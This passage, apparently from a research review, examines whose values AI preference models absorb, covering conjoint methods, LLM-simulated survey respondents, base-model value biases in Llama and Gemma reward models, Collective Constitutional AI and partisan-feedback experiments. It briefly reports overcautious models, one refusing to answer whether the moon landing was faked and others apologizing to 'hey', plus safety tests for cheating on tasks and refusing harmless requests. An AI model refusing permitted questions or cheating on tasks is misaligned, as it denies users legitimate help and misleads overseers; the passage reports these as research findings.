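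Some language models barely trade features off at all. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger sum later. GPT-3.5's willingness to wait depended only on the length of the delay. When the extra wait was three years, it made no difference whether the later reward was 1,157 tokens or 27,000. GPT-4 did respond to the amount but was still much less patient than people, and it became more patient when asked to explain its reasoning before choosing. Some AI labelers also reason before they choose, so the same labeler could produce training data with different trade-offs depending on whether it is told to reason first.

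More capable models at least choose consistently. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, drawn from a set of 500. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle. This test is informative for an AI labeler but not for a preference model that gives each answer a single score, because such scores can't form a cycle whatever they reward. Mazeika and colleagues also caution against confusing a preference model with a language model's own values. All the experiments described here tested language models, so they bear more directly on AI labelers than on the preference models trained from their choices.

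### Majorities, strength of feeling and baselines

An AMCE combines how many people prefer a feature with how much it matters to them. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed that a feature's AMCE can therefore be positive even when most people prefer the alternative.

*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (2023), a reply by Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, shows how with an example. Voters rank eight candidates who differ on three yes-or-no features. Thirty percent of voters strongly prefer candidates with feature A, giving them an average rank of 2.5, against 6.5 for those without it. The other 70% mildly prefer candidates without A, giving them an average rank of 4, against 5 for those with it. Each place in the ranking raises a candidate's chance of winning by one in eight, so A adds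 50 points among the first group and subtracts 12.5 among the second. The AMCE is 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 12.5, or about +6 points, even though most voters prefer candidates without A.

Bansak and colleagues argue that researchers studying elections need the AMCE because it equals a feature's average effect on a candidate's vote share. For example, most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if all else were equal. But real candidates differ in many ways at once, so such a weak preference would hardly affect the result, and the AMCE would be close to zero.

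The argument made by Bansak and colleagues carries over fairly well to preference models. A model fitted to the pooled choices of many raters also learns how often answers win, so strong preferences of a minority can outweigh weak preferences of the majority. Its AMCEs can therefore be compared directly with a population's. But even a perfect match wouldn't justify saying that the model prefers what most Brazilians prefer. That would require showing Brazilians pairs of answers that differ in only one feature, since they conclude that a conjoint experiment of the usual size can't measure what share of people favor a feature.

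Comparing several groups is also harder when a feature has more than two levels, because every AMCE is measured from a baseline level that the researcher picks. The table gives invented marginal means for the tone of an answer.

| Tone | Model | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 50% | 56% | 47% |
| Neutral | 54% | 51% | 51% |
| Joking | 46% | 43% | 52% |

With a formal tone as the baseline, the AMCEs of neutral and joking answers are +4 and −4 for the model, −5 and −13 for Group A, and +4 and +5 for Group B, so the model looks closer to Group B. With joking as the baseline, the AMCEs of formal and neutral answers are +4 and +8 for the model, +13 and +8 for Group A, and −5 and −1 for Group B. The model now looks closer to Group A, although the underlying choices are the same. Marginal means need no baseline, and the model's differ from each group's by four points on average.

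*Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) demonstrates the problem using published political studies. It recommends reporting marginal means, along with a single statistical test of whether the groups' preferences differ. If a study used only AMCEs to identify the population closest to a preference model, its result could reflect little more than its choice of baseline. With two-level features, as in the example about the job abroad, switching the baseline only reverses the signs of the AMCEs.

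### Can language models stand in for the respondents?

Having language models play the respondents would be much cheaper than surveying people in several countries. Hung, Midha and colleagues tested this approach in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (September 2026), using six published conjoint studies on topics such as immigration, housing and women in politics. They gave a language model each original respondent's demographic details and the pairs of profiles that person had seen. They did this with five models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

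The simulated respondents passed both tests of how often each level appeared in the chosen profiles, in all 13 set-ups and with all five models. These tests are easy to pass. In the example about the job abroad, 62% of the answers that X chose put the user's wishes first, compared with 50% for someone choosing by coin toss. Those two figures are about 0.09 apart on the distance measure that Hung and colleagues used, which is within the passing threshold of 0.3. A coin toss could also pass their correlation test where features have different numbers of levels, because a level that competes with one alternative appears more often by chance than a level that competes with five.

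Results were worse on the quantities that matter for identifying a population. The simulated AMCEs usually had the right sign, but they often differed from the human ones by more than five percentage points, which is the size of the median effect in 15 widely cited conjoint experiments. Estimates for subgroups were less accurate than those for whole samples. Replacing one language model with another often changed the estimates by more than sampling error would, so the choice of model could determine which group appeared to match.

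No model reproduced individual people's choices well enough to pass. This failure is less informative, because two people of the same age, sex and party also often disagree, and the threshold was not based on how well one person's choices would predict the other's.

The accuracy may even be overstated, since the models' training data probably included descriptions of the original studies. But Hung and colleagues chose affordable models rather than the most advanced ones, so stronger models might do better.

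Using simulated people to test a preference model would also be circular. If GPT-4o supplied both the comparisons used for training and the simulated Brazilians used for testing, a close match might only show that GPT-4o's outputs are consistent with each other. The reference population has to consist of real people, although simulated respondents can help researchers find badly designed questions before a survey begins.

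## Llama and Gemma preference models trained on the same data

Training different base models on identical comparisons is one way to find out whether a preference model's resemblance to a population came from the feedback or from the base model. Neither a survey nor a conjoint experiment can show this. If the feedback determines the values in the scores, the resulting preference models should be alike.

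*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, by Brian Christian and six colleagues, compares a preference model built on Meta's Llama with one built on Google's Gemma. After training on the same 77,000 comparisons, the two models still differed in how they ranked words for two basic human values.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

The method comes from an earlier paper, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), which studied ten openly available preference models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. Language models read text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation or bits of code. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and Gemma 2 has about 256,000.

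In an exhaustive token search, the researchers pair a question with every token in the vocabulary, have the preference model score each one as a complete answer, and sort the results. Nobody has to choose the answer options in advance, and there is no sampling error. However, the method works only for questions with one-word answers, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

Two of the ten models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", along with "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest, with "love" and "life" close behind, and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of code in the Llama-based one.

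The base model accounted for about 27% of the variance in how differently the ten models ranked the tokens. But when Christian and colleagues considered several factors together, a model's position on the RewardBench leaderboard explained much more than its base model did, and the base model's contribution was only borderline significant. Leaderboard position and base model are hard to separate in this sample because three of the four Gemma models placed above every Llama model.

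The same paper compares the models with 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users of EloEverything, a website where people pick which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. The average Kendall correlation between a model's ranking and the human one was 0.29, so the two rankings put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Two models agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs. Preference models can therefore share many priorities that a large group of people doesn't. But the users chose to visit the site and don't represent any defined public, so the lower agreement with them isn't enough to conclude that the models fail to match a population.

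### Agency and communion

For the 2026 paper, the researchers replaced the anecdote about love and freedom with a systematic test. They used a dictionary of words for agency and communion, which psychologists call the "Big Two". Agency covers individual goals (such as "success" and "freedom"), and communion covers relationships (such as "love" and "family"). They asked the ten preference models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

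When asked about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, which the researchers call medium.

These preferences are relative. Even for Llama-based models, the ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. For Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 and 0.

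The questions about the worst thing work like reverse-worded items in a survey. The differences in agency and communion reversed on them, so those differences reflect more than a general tendency to score certain words highly.

A second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, gave less consistent results, so the finding about agency and communion is more reliable. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. Only the difference in words about care, which Gemma-based models favored, clearly reversed between the two questions.

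### Tracing the difference to the base models

The ten models also differ in size, developer and training data, so the comparison can't show that the base model caused the gap. The researchers next gave the same questions to the language models themselves, using the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and recorded the probability of each word as the answer. Llama again ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The versions with only pretraining showed the same difference, so it existed before either company trained its model to chat.

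They also expressed the difference between the two language models as a set of scores. The formula from Rafailov and colleagues that links scores to the best policy also works backwards. Given a starting model and a finished one, it yields the scores that would turn the first into the second. With Gemma as the start and Llama as the finish, the implicit reward for answer y to prompt x is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

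Here π is the probability that a model gives to the answer, and c(x) depends only on the prompt and can be ignored. The formula describes the difference between Llama and Gemma in the same terms as a preference model, although Llama was not made by training Gemma.

Very rare tokens cause trouble. If Gemma gives a scrap of code a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a billion, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9. A word that rises from 10% to 40% gets only 1.4, although this is the difference a user would notice. The researchers therefore weighted each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, p for Gemma and q for Llama:

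$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q-\log p)$$

The common word now scores 0.35 and the code fragment scores close to zero. To check the measure, the researchers trained a version of Gemma to answer with one of ten words, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared this version with the original, those ten words scored highest.

Of the 85,517 tokens in the comparison between Llama and Gemma, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score. "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of seven Llama 3 and three Gemma 2 chat models, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time. The gap tended to grow with model size, so it isn't limited to small models. But all 21 results come from one question and two model families, so they are far from independent.

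### Training both on identical comparisons

The controlled experiment started from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. The researchers trained both with the same comparisons and settings, saved a copy every 1,000 steps, and ran the token search on each copy. The main run used 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset. Other runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 from Unified Feedback, a much larger dataset.

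In the Skywork run, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies. It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. The feedback moved the two models towards each other. Gemma's scores rose for words like "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while Llama's rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy".

| Comparisons | Dataset | Base models | Gap at the end of training |
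|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 to 53,000 | Unified Feedback | Llama and Gemma | Remained |
| 77,000 | Skywork | Llama and Gemma | Narrower, but remained |
| 106,000 | Unified Feedback | Llama and Gemma | Mitigated |
| 106,000 | Unified Feedback | Qwen and Llama | Remained |
| More than 630,000 | Mixture, including Skywork | Llama and Gemma, trained by others | Large |

The amount of data mattered more than the choice of dataset, and the researchers estimate that reducing the difference took about 100,000 comparisons or more. That estimate depends heavily on one Llama–Gemma pair trained on 106,000 comparisons. It also didn't hold for Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Qwen-based preference model favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and that tendency didn't weaken at all during the Skywork run.

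The pair in the last row came from the developer of the "love" and "freedom" models. Its large gap is weaker evidence than it looks because the pair was trained with an unusual method, which *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) introduced. The method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve the base model's values.

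Two choices in the controlled runs could also have helped preserve the base models' leanings. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network fixed. Training the whole network on the feedback might have changed the scores more. They also started from chat versions, which Meta and Google had already tuned, partly on human preferences. The lean was present after pretraining, but some of what remained after the new feedback may have come from that earlier tuning. Repeating the experiment with the pretrained versions would show how much the tuning contributed.

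### What the comparisons were about

The Skywork data may have contained little about love or freedom. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) lists the source of every label in the first release, which had about 5,000 more pairs than the version used in the experiment. People labeled 17% of the pairs, GPT-4 labeled 10%, and ArmoRM, another preference model, labeled the other 73%. Of the pairs ArmoRM labeled, half were math problems and 14% were about coding.

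Such data can teach a preference model to reward a correct proof but provide little information about whether freedom matters more than friendship. On questions the labels don't cover, the base model's associations probably determine the score. The same number of comparisons about family duties and career choices might have closed the gap much sooner, but the experiment didn't vary the subject matter.

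One-word answers are also unlike the training data, where the average answer was 527 tokens long, so the token search may exaggerate the base model's influence on the scores of ordinary answers. In their 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns to those for single tokens. But they couldn't search exhaustively, and they didn't formally test whether their other findings held for longer answers.

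Base models can also affect scores through style. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that preference models rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher. Among the five preference models it tested, an older one built on DeBERTa favored long answers, while several newer ones penalized them. Developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove a preference for length, so the data probably explains at least part of the difference.

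### Similar results in chatbots

Several studies of policies suggest the same thing, though they don't measure preference models directly. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots stories in which someone has to comment on, for example, a friend's bad cake, and had them pick one of eight phrases, such as "not amazing". From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each chatbot gave to being informative, being kind, and appearing to be both.

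Researchers trained chat versions of Qwen and Llama on two feedback datasets with two training methods, eight combinations in all. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama on both datasets, and the two models' profiles didn't converge.

The datasets still had an effect. Both models put more weight on information when trained on UltraFeedback, which contains GPT-4's judgments, and more weight on kindness when trained on a dataset of human judgments from Anthropic. The datasets' different aims could explain this result even if the AI and human raters did not differ. Anthropic collected its data partly to make a model harmless, while UltraFeedback puts more emphasis on truthfulness and following instructions.

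In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions that Llama and Qwen models expressed on topics such as immigration and abortion. Training on example conversations set these positions early, and further training on the same two feedback datasets hardly moved them. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers expressed much the same position and differed in style or length, which the paper offers as a reason why feedback often changes so little.

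The researchers then made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Direct preference optimization on these pairs shifted the models' positions substantially. Reinforcement learning with a separate preference model still had almost no effect, probably because this method penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. A preference model may therefore have learned something even if the policy trained with it barely changes. Starling's chatbot, which kept its base model's ranking of countries, may be another example.

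Google DeepMind found something similar in Gemini. Versions that had only been pretrained and then trained on examples behaved much like the released models on a range of safety tests. The tests covered behavior such as cheating on tasks and refusing harmless requests, but not topics on which populations hold different opinions.

When feedback does state a group's opinions, it can change a model's answers substantially. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took Pew questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers, and varied each group's share of the training data. The models' answers shifted towards the group with the larger share, usually by more than its share would suggest. But after direct preference optimization on an even mix, models that had begun with a strong partisan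 lean mostly kept it.

### Why the scores don't reveal who gave the feedback

If a survey found that Brazilians name communion words as the greatest thing more often than Canadians do, the Gemma-based model from the Skywork run would look more Brazilian and the Llama-based one more Canadian. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the two models had learned from different raters, even though they were trained on the same labels.

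The same uncertainty affects Starling and Ultra, which share a main labeler (GPT-4) and a base model (Llama 2). If their scores match the opinions of some group of Americans, the match could come from either or both.

Feedback also changed the scores in the controlled runs, and commercial developers often use far more of it than those runs did. According to the Skywork developers, Meta trained the preference models for Llama 2 on about 2.9 million comparisons, 27 times as many as in the largest controlled run. The base model may matter much less at that scale, although the Qwen result is a reason not to assume so.

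The word lists also don't identify a population. The dictionary measures themes in language, and the researchers didn't ask a sample of any public to rank its words. Gemma leans towards communion even though it comes from an American company, as Llama does, which counts against attributing the difference between Llama and Qwen to American individualism and Chinese collectivism. Three model families are also too few to link the lean to a country.

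The experiment shows that if a preference model trained from a single base model matches a population's values, that isn't enough to attribute the match to the raters. A stronger design would train several base models on labels from one population, then train fresh copies on labels from another. If switching the labels moves the scores in the same direction on Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the labels caused the change, wherever each model started.

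## Experiments that change whose views stand behind the feedback

Surveys can show whom a preference model resembles, but finding the source of its values requires an experiment. Researchers have changed who writes the constitution, who rates the answers, and which party's supporters make up a simulated audience. They almost always measured the finished chatbot instead of the preference model. A difference between two chatbots therefore shows that the effect of the change lasted through training, but if there is no difference, the effect could have disappeared at any step.

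### A constitution from about 1,000 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that runs public consultations on AI, asked Americans to help write a chatbot's rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two organizations turned the replies into a constitution and trained a model on it.

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not allow matching by race. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months, because pilots without this filter had produced spam and off-topic suggestions. The filter probably made the sample closer to American adults who follow AI than to all American adults, and matching on age or income can't correct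 for that. Huang and colleagues expected little bias from the filter, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but many people who have heard of a product have neither read about the technology nor talked about it.

Participants used Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organizers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants added 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that a constitution can't fulfill, such as having the AI report illegal activity. The average participant cast 34 votes, and so judged at most about an eighth of the 275 statements that remained.

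Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and in this case it found two. The organizers ranked each statement s by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the estimated shares of each group g that agree with it:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Suppose one group has 800 members, of whom 95% agree with a statement, and the other has 200 members, of whom 60% agree. Overall support is 88%, but the consensus score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723, so this statement would be left out. A statement that both groups support equally needs about 85% support in each.

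The rule keeps a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also removes nearly everything on which the groups disagree. For example, it excluded both a statement that the AI should put the common good above individual rights and a statement that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. These are the kinds of questions that could distinguish one population's values from another's.

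The organizers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number, which put the cutoff at 0.723. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for an AI labeler, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Merging affects training because Constitutional AI draws a principle at random for each comparison, so an idea that appears in three principles is used about three times as often as an idea that appears in one. Anthropic's constitution uses the word "harmless" six times, but merging removed most emphasis of this kind from the public constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the post announcing the experiment, the organizers were unsure whether merging was the right choice.

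Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the 75 public principles alongside the company's 58. About half the ideas overlap. The public principles put more weight on objectivity, balance and accessibility for people with disabilities. They contain nothing like Anthropic's four principles about offending people from non-Western or poorer societies, although the organizers had called for respect for non-Western perspectives in one of their opening statements. Some of the public principles also conflict with each other, and participants had no way to say which should take priority. For example, one favors the answer most likely to go along with a conversation "without filter", while another favors the least dangerous or hateful answer.

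### Why a different author made little difference

Huang and colleagues used the Constitutional AI procedure to train two models the size of Claude Instant, a smaller Anthropic chatbot of the time. The AI labeler applied the public constitution for one model and Anthropic's constitution for the other, called the standard model. Both preference models also learned from the same human comparisons on helpfulness, and the pretraining data, prompts, training settings and random seed were the same for both models.

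| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School math (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, Elo rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |
| Stereotypes (BBQ) | Less bias in all nine categories | More bias |
| Match with US political groups | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | Higher |

The models were practically equal in ability. The Elo ratings come from people who chatted with two models at once and picked the better reply. The standard model led by 22 points on harmlessness, a slight advantage that corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

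On the Pew questions in OpinionQA, both chatbots answered more like liberals than conservatives, and changing the constitution didn't measurably change this. The public model matched every political group less well than the standard model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of the principles about impartiality. A constitution written by Americans therefore made a chatbot's survey answers less like those of Americans. The participants had said how a chatbot should behave, and people with firm political views may well want one that stays out of politics, so an opinion survey is a poor test of whether a model does what the public asked.

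The improvement on BBQ was largest for disability and physical appearance. The public constitution's principle about disabilities might explain the improvement for disability, but none of its principles mentions appearance. Anthropic described the overall difference in bias as clear but small. Each constitution had only one finished model, so some of the difference could be chance variation in training.

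Differences were easier to see in free conversation, at least on prompts the researchers wrote to bring them out. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

The choice of prompts probably limited the effect. Anthropic trained both models on the same prompts, which it called "likely a mistake" because some of the public principles had no bearing on those prompts. A principle about disabled users, for example, can change a label only if the two answers being compared differ in how well they serve disabled users.

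The constitution also controlled only part of the feedback. Early versions of both models overemphasized harmlessness so much that they answered "hey" with an apology for their previous responses. The developers traced this to the large share of harmlessness data in the preference models' training and gave that data less weight. This stopped the apologies, but it must also have reduced the influence of whichever constitution the labeler was using.

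Even where a principle did apply, the same labeler interpreted both constitutions. If one answer is polite and the other insulting, "most respectful" and "least negative, insulting, harassing, or hateful" lead to the same choice. Counting how often the labeler chose different answers under the two constitutions would show how much the change of author could have mattered. If only one label in twenty differed, we would expect the chatbots to be similar. Scoring the same answers with both preference models would then show how much of the difference in labels they had learned.

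### Audiences that were 90% Democratic or 90% Republican

A later experiment used political feedback that differed as much as possible. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) started from evidence that Americans choose chatbots partly along party lines. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats are more likely to pick Claude. If each company learns from its own users, the chatbots might diverge.

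The researchers took 500 OpinionQA questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ widely and had a base model write eight answers to each. Fifty simulated users then each supplied one comparison per question. Each user had a 90% chance of being a Democrat for one copy of the model and a 90% chance of being a Republican for the other. A simulated Democrat preferred the answer with the most support among Democrats in Pew's polls and rejected the one with the least. The researchers then trained each copy on its comparisons using direct preference optimization.

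Törnberg and colleagues tested both copies on 160 questions left out of training. One measure was the share of questions on which the copies chose different answers. The other asked whether the differences had the expected direction. If s_D(a) and s_R(a) are the shares of Democrats and Republicans who chose answer a, the directional gap on a question is

$$\Delta=\left[s_D(a_1)-s_R(a_1)\right]-\left[s_D(a_2)-s_R(a_2)\right]$$

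where a₁ is the answer from the copy with the Democratic audience and a₂ the answer from the copy with the Republican one. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans chose a₁, while 30% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans chose a₂. The gap is then 0.35 − (−0.25) = 0.60. It is zero when both copies give the same answer.

| Model | Different answers, main experiment | Different answers, weaker training |
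|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | Not tested |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |

The main figures are averages over five runs. The directional gap was positive in all five runs for every model, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time for any one model. But the paper's estimates of how fast the models adapt imply that the gap was small, averaging about 0.02 to 0.05. Many of the changed answers must have been about equally popular with both parties, or have moved against the feedback and canceled out other changes.

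Weaker training, with half as many passes through the data and a third of the learning rate, nearly removed the difference. In a test on a smaller Qwen model, Törnberg and colleagues also reduced the difference by replacing more and more of each partisan audience with users drawn from the whole survey population. The share of answers that differed fell from 31.9% with separate audiences to 16.9% when half the users came from the common pool and 3.8% when all of them did. The directional gap fell from 0.057 to 0.009.

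The main experiment had no pair of copies trained on the same kind of audience, so it didn't measure how much two copies differ by chance alone. That last condition, full pooling, gives a rough estimate. Both copies learned from separate random draws of the same population and still disagreed on 3.8% of questions, though this figure comes from a single run on one small model.

The simulated feedback was much more partisan than real feedback would be, because every simulated Democrat sided with the Democratic majority and every simulated Republican with the Republican one. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans prefer the first of two answers. In a real audience that was 90% Democratic, 52.5% of people would prefer that answer, compared with 32.5% in an audience that was 90% Republican. In the simulation, those figures become 90% and 10%, so the difference grows from 20 points to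 80. Törnberg and colleagues present the design as a stress test, not as an estimate for commercial chatbots.

Within those limits, the experiment is good evidence that the source of feedback can change a model's opinions. The effect sometimes reached topics that the feedback didn't cover. When the researchers removed a whole area such as foreign policy from training, the Qwen copies still differed on that area in the expected direction. For Mistral this held mainly for economic policy, and for GPT-OSS the direction depended on the topic and the wording of the prompt. The same training changed Qwen's answers more than three times as often as Mistral's, so the base model affects how much of an audience's politics a model picks up.

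### Feedback from real groups of people

Differences between real raters are less clear-cut than those between simulated ones. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an opt-in panel, for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. Each person rated five chatbot answers to gender-related prompts for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did.

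The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of seven models on different groups' ratings. Copies trained on liberals' ratings improved 5.0 percentage points more in emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on White versus Black raters' ratings produced a gap of 4.7 points on the same quality, and training on women's versus men's ratings produced a gap of 3.4 points on toxicity. Members of the same group also often disagreed. Agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

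How Ali and colleagues combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Keeping every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority vote. A developer could therefore recruit a balanced group of raters and still lose much of the benefit by taking a majority vote. The researchers measured the models' toxicity and emotional awareness, so their results show that who the raters were affected the models, but not that any model came to share its raters' opinions.

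A smaller experiment, reported in a forum post, tested for such opinions directly, using PRISM conversations on neutral subjects with raters from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. For each country, the experimenters trained a separate copy of a very small Qwen model on about 600 comparisons. They then compared all four copies with national opinion on GlobalOpinionsQA questions. If raters' values pass into a model through everyday conversation, each copy should match its own raters' country better than the other copies do.

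The copies showed no such pattern. All four were closer to American and British opinion, with similarity scores of about 0.74, than to Chilean and Mexican opinion, at 0.70 to 0.72. The copy trained on British raters matched Chileans very slightly better than the copy trained on Chilean raters did. The American copy used slightly more colons and the British copy slightly more question marks, but a classifier given 22 features of style could tell the two apart only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

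The post also reports an "own-country advantage", which is a copy's score with its raters' country minus its average score with the other three. This was about +0.02 for the American and British copies and negative for the other two. The measure is misleading because copies that learned nothing from their raters would produce the same pattern if they all scored 0.74 with Americans and Britons and 0.71 with Chileans and Mexicans. The advantage would then be +0.02 for the American and British copies and −0.02 for the other two. Comparing the four copies on one country's answers avoids this problem, and that comparison showed no transfer.

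The result is preliminary because it rests on one tiny model and a few hundred comparisons per country. PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts, so the copies' training data differed in subject matter as well as in raters. Still, the result fits the partisan experiment and the *Value Drifts* results from the previous section, in which feedback moved opinions mainly when the compared answers took different positions.

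Even training a model for a specific culture can fail to make its answers more like those of people from that culture. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning for German or Mexican culture, using a score for how closely their answers reproduce those of surveyed groups. German fine-tuning improved the score in 42.5% of 1,440 comparisons and lowered it in 49.7%. The Mexican figures were 40.8% and 48.5%. For groups within the target country, each kind of fine-tuning improved the score in only 18 of 48 comparisons.

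### OpenAI's rules and the rankings of 1,000 people

OpenAI has compared its written rules, the Model Spec, with the public's preferences, but did not train a model on the result. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values differ. For each prompt, they ranked four answers by their own preference. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

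When GPT-5 Thinking ranked answers using the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80% depends on the model as well as the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. If it agreed with people almost as often when it ranked the answers without the Model Spec, the 80% would reflect the model more than the rules. The 80% is also an average across 19 countries, so it doesn't show whether the rules suit some countries better than others.

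OpenAI proposed changes based on the disagreements. After an internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. In that review, it also weighed its safety policy and risks the participants had not considered, such as large-scale political manipulation. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of reasons drawn from the same participants. They rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. The full version keeps about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including conflicting ones. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary and another is to include the Islamic context. A shorter core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible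 criteria per prompt, and the researchers warn that it "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

A list of criteria like this can score answers in place of a preference model. An answer gets points for each criterion it meets, and its score is the total. In the full version, a criterion's points are its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one with the same average rated by one person.

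Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores by having 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. In pairs of answers, the higher-scoring one matched a given person's preference a little over 60% of the time and the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. The second figure is higher because combining rankings hides disagreement. If 60% of people prefer one answer in every pair, a score that always favors that answer will match the crowd every time but the typical individual only 60% of the time. The core version did as well as the full one on both measures, so these tests would not reveal the loss of a minority's criteria.

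### When the source has to be a representative sample

Anthropic and OpenAI both sought a broad range of participants, but whether a sample needs to be representative depends on the participants' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for people who rate answers. They can extend the designer's judgment to cases the designer has no time for, provide evidence, or have the authority to decide how the system should behave. Since the evidence can be about either facts or a community's preferences, these roles lead to four ways of choosing raters.

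| Role | Whom to choose | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designer | People who judge as the designer would | As error |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Usually as error |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | A representative sample, as in a poll | As part of the finding |
| Authority | A random, representative group | As something to settle by a fair rule |

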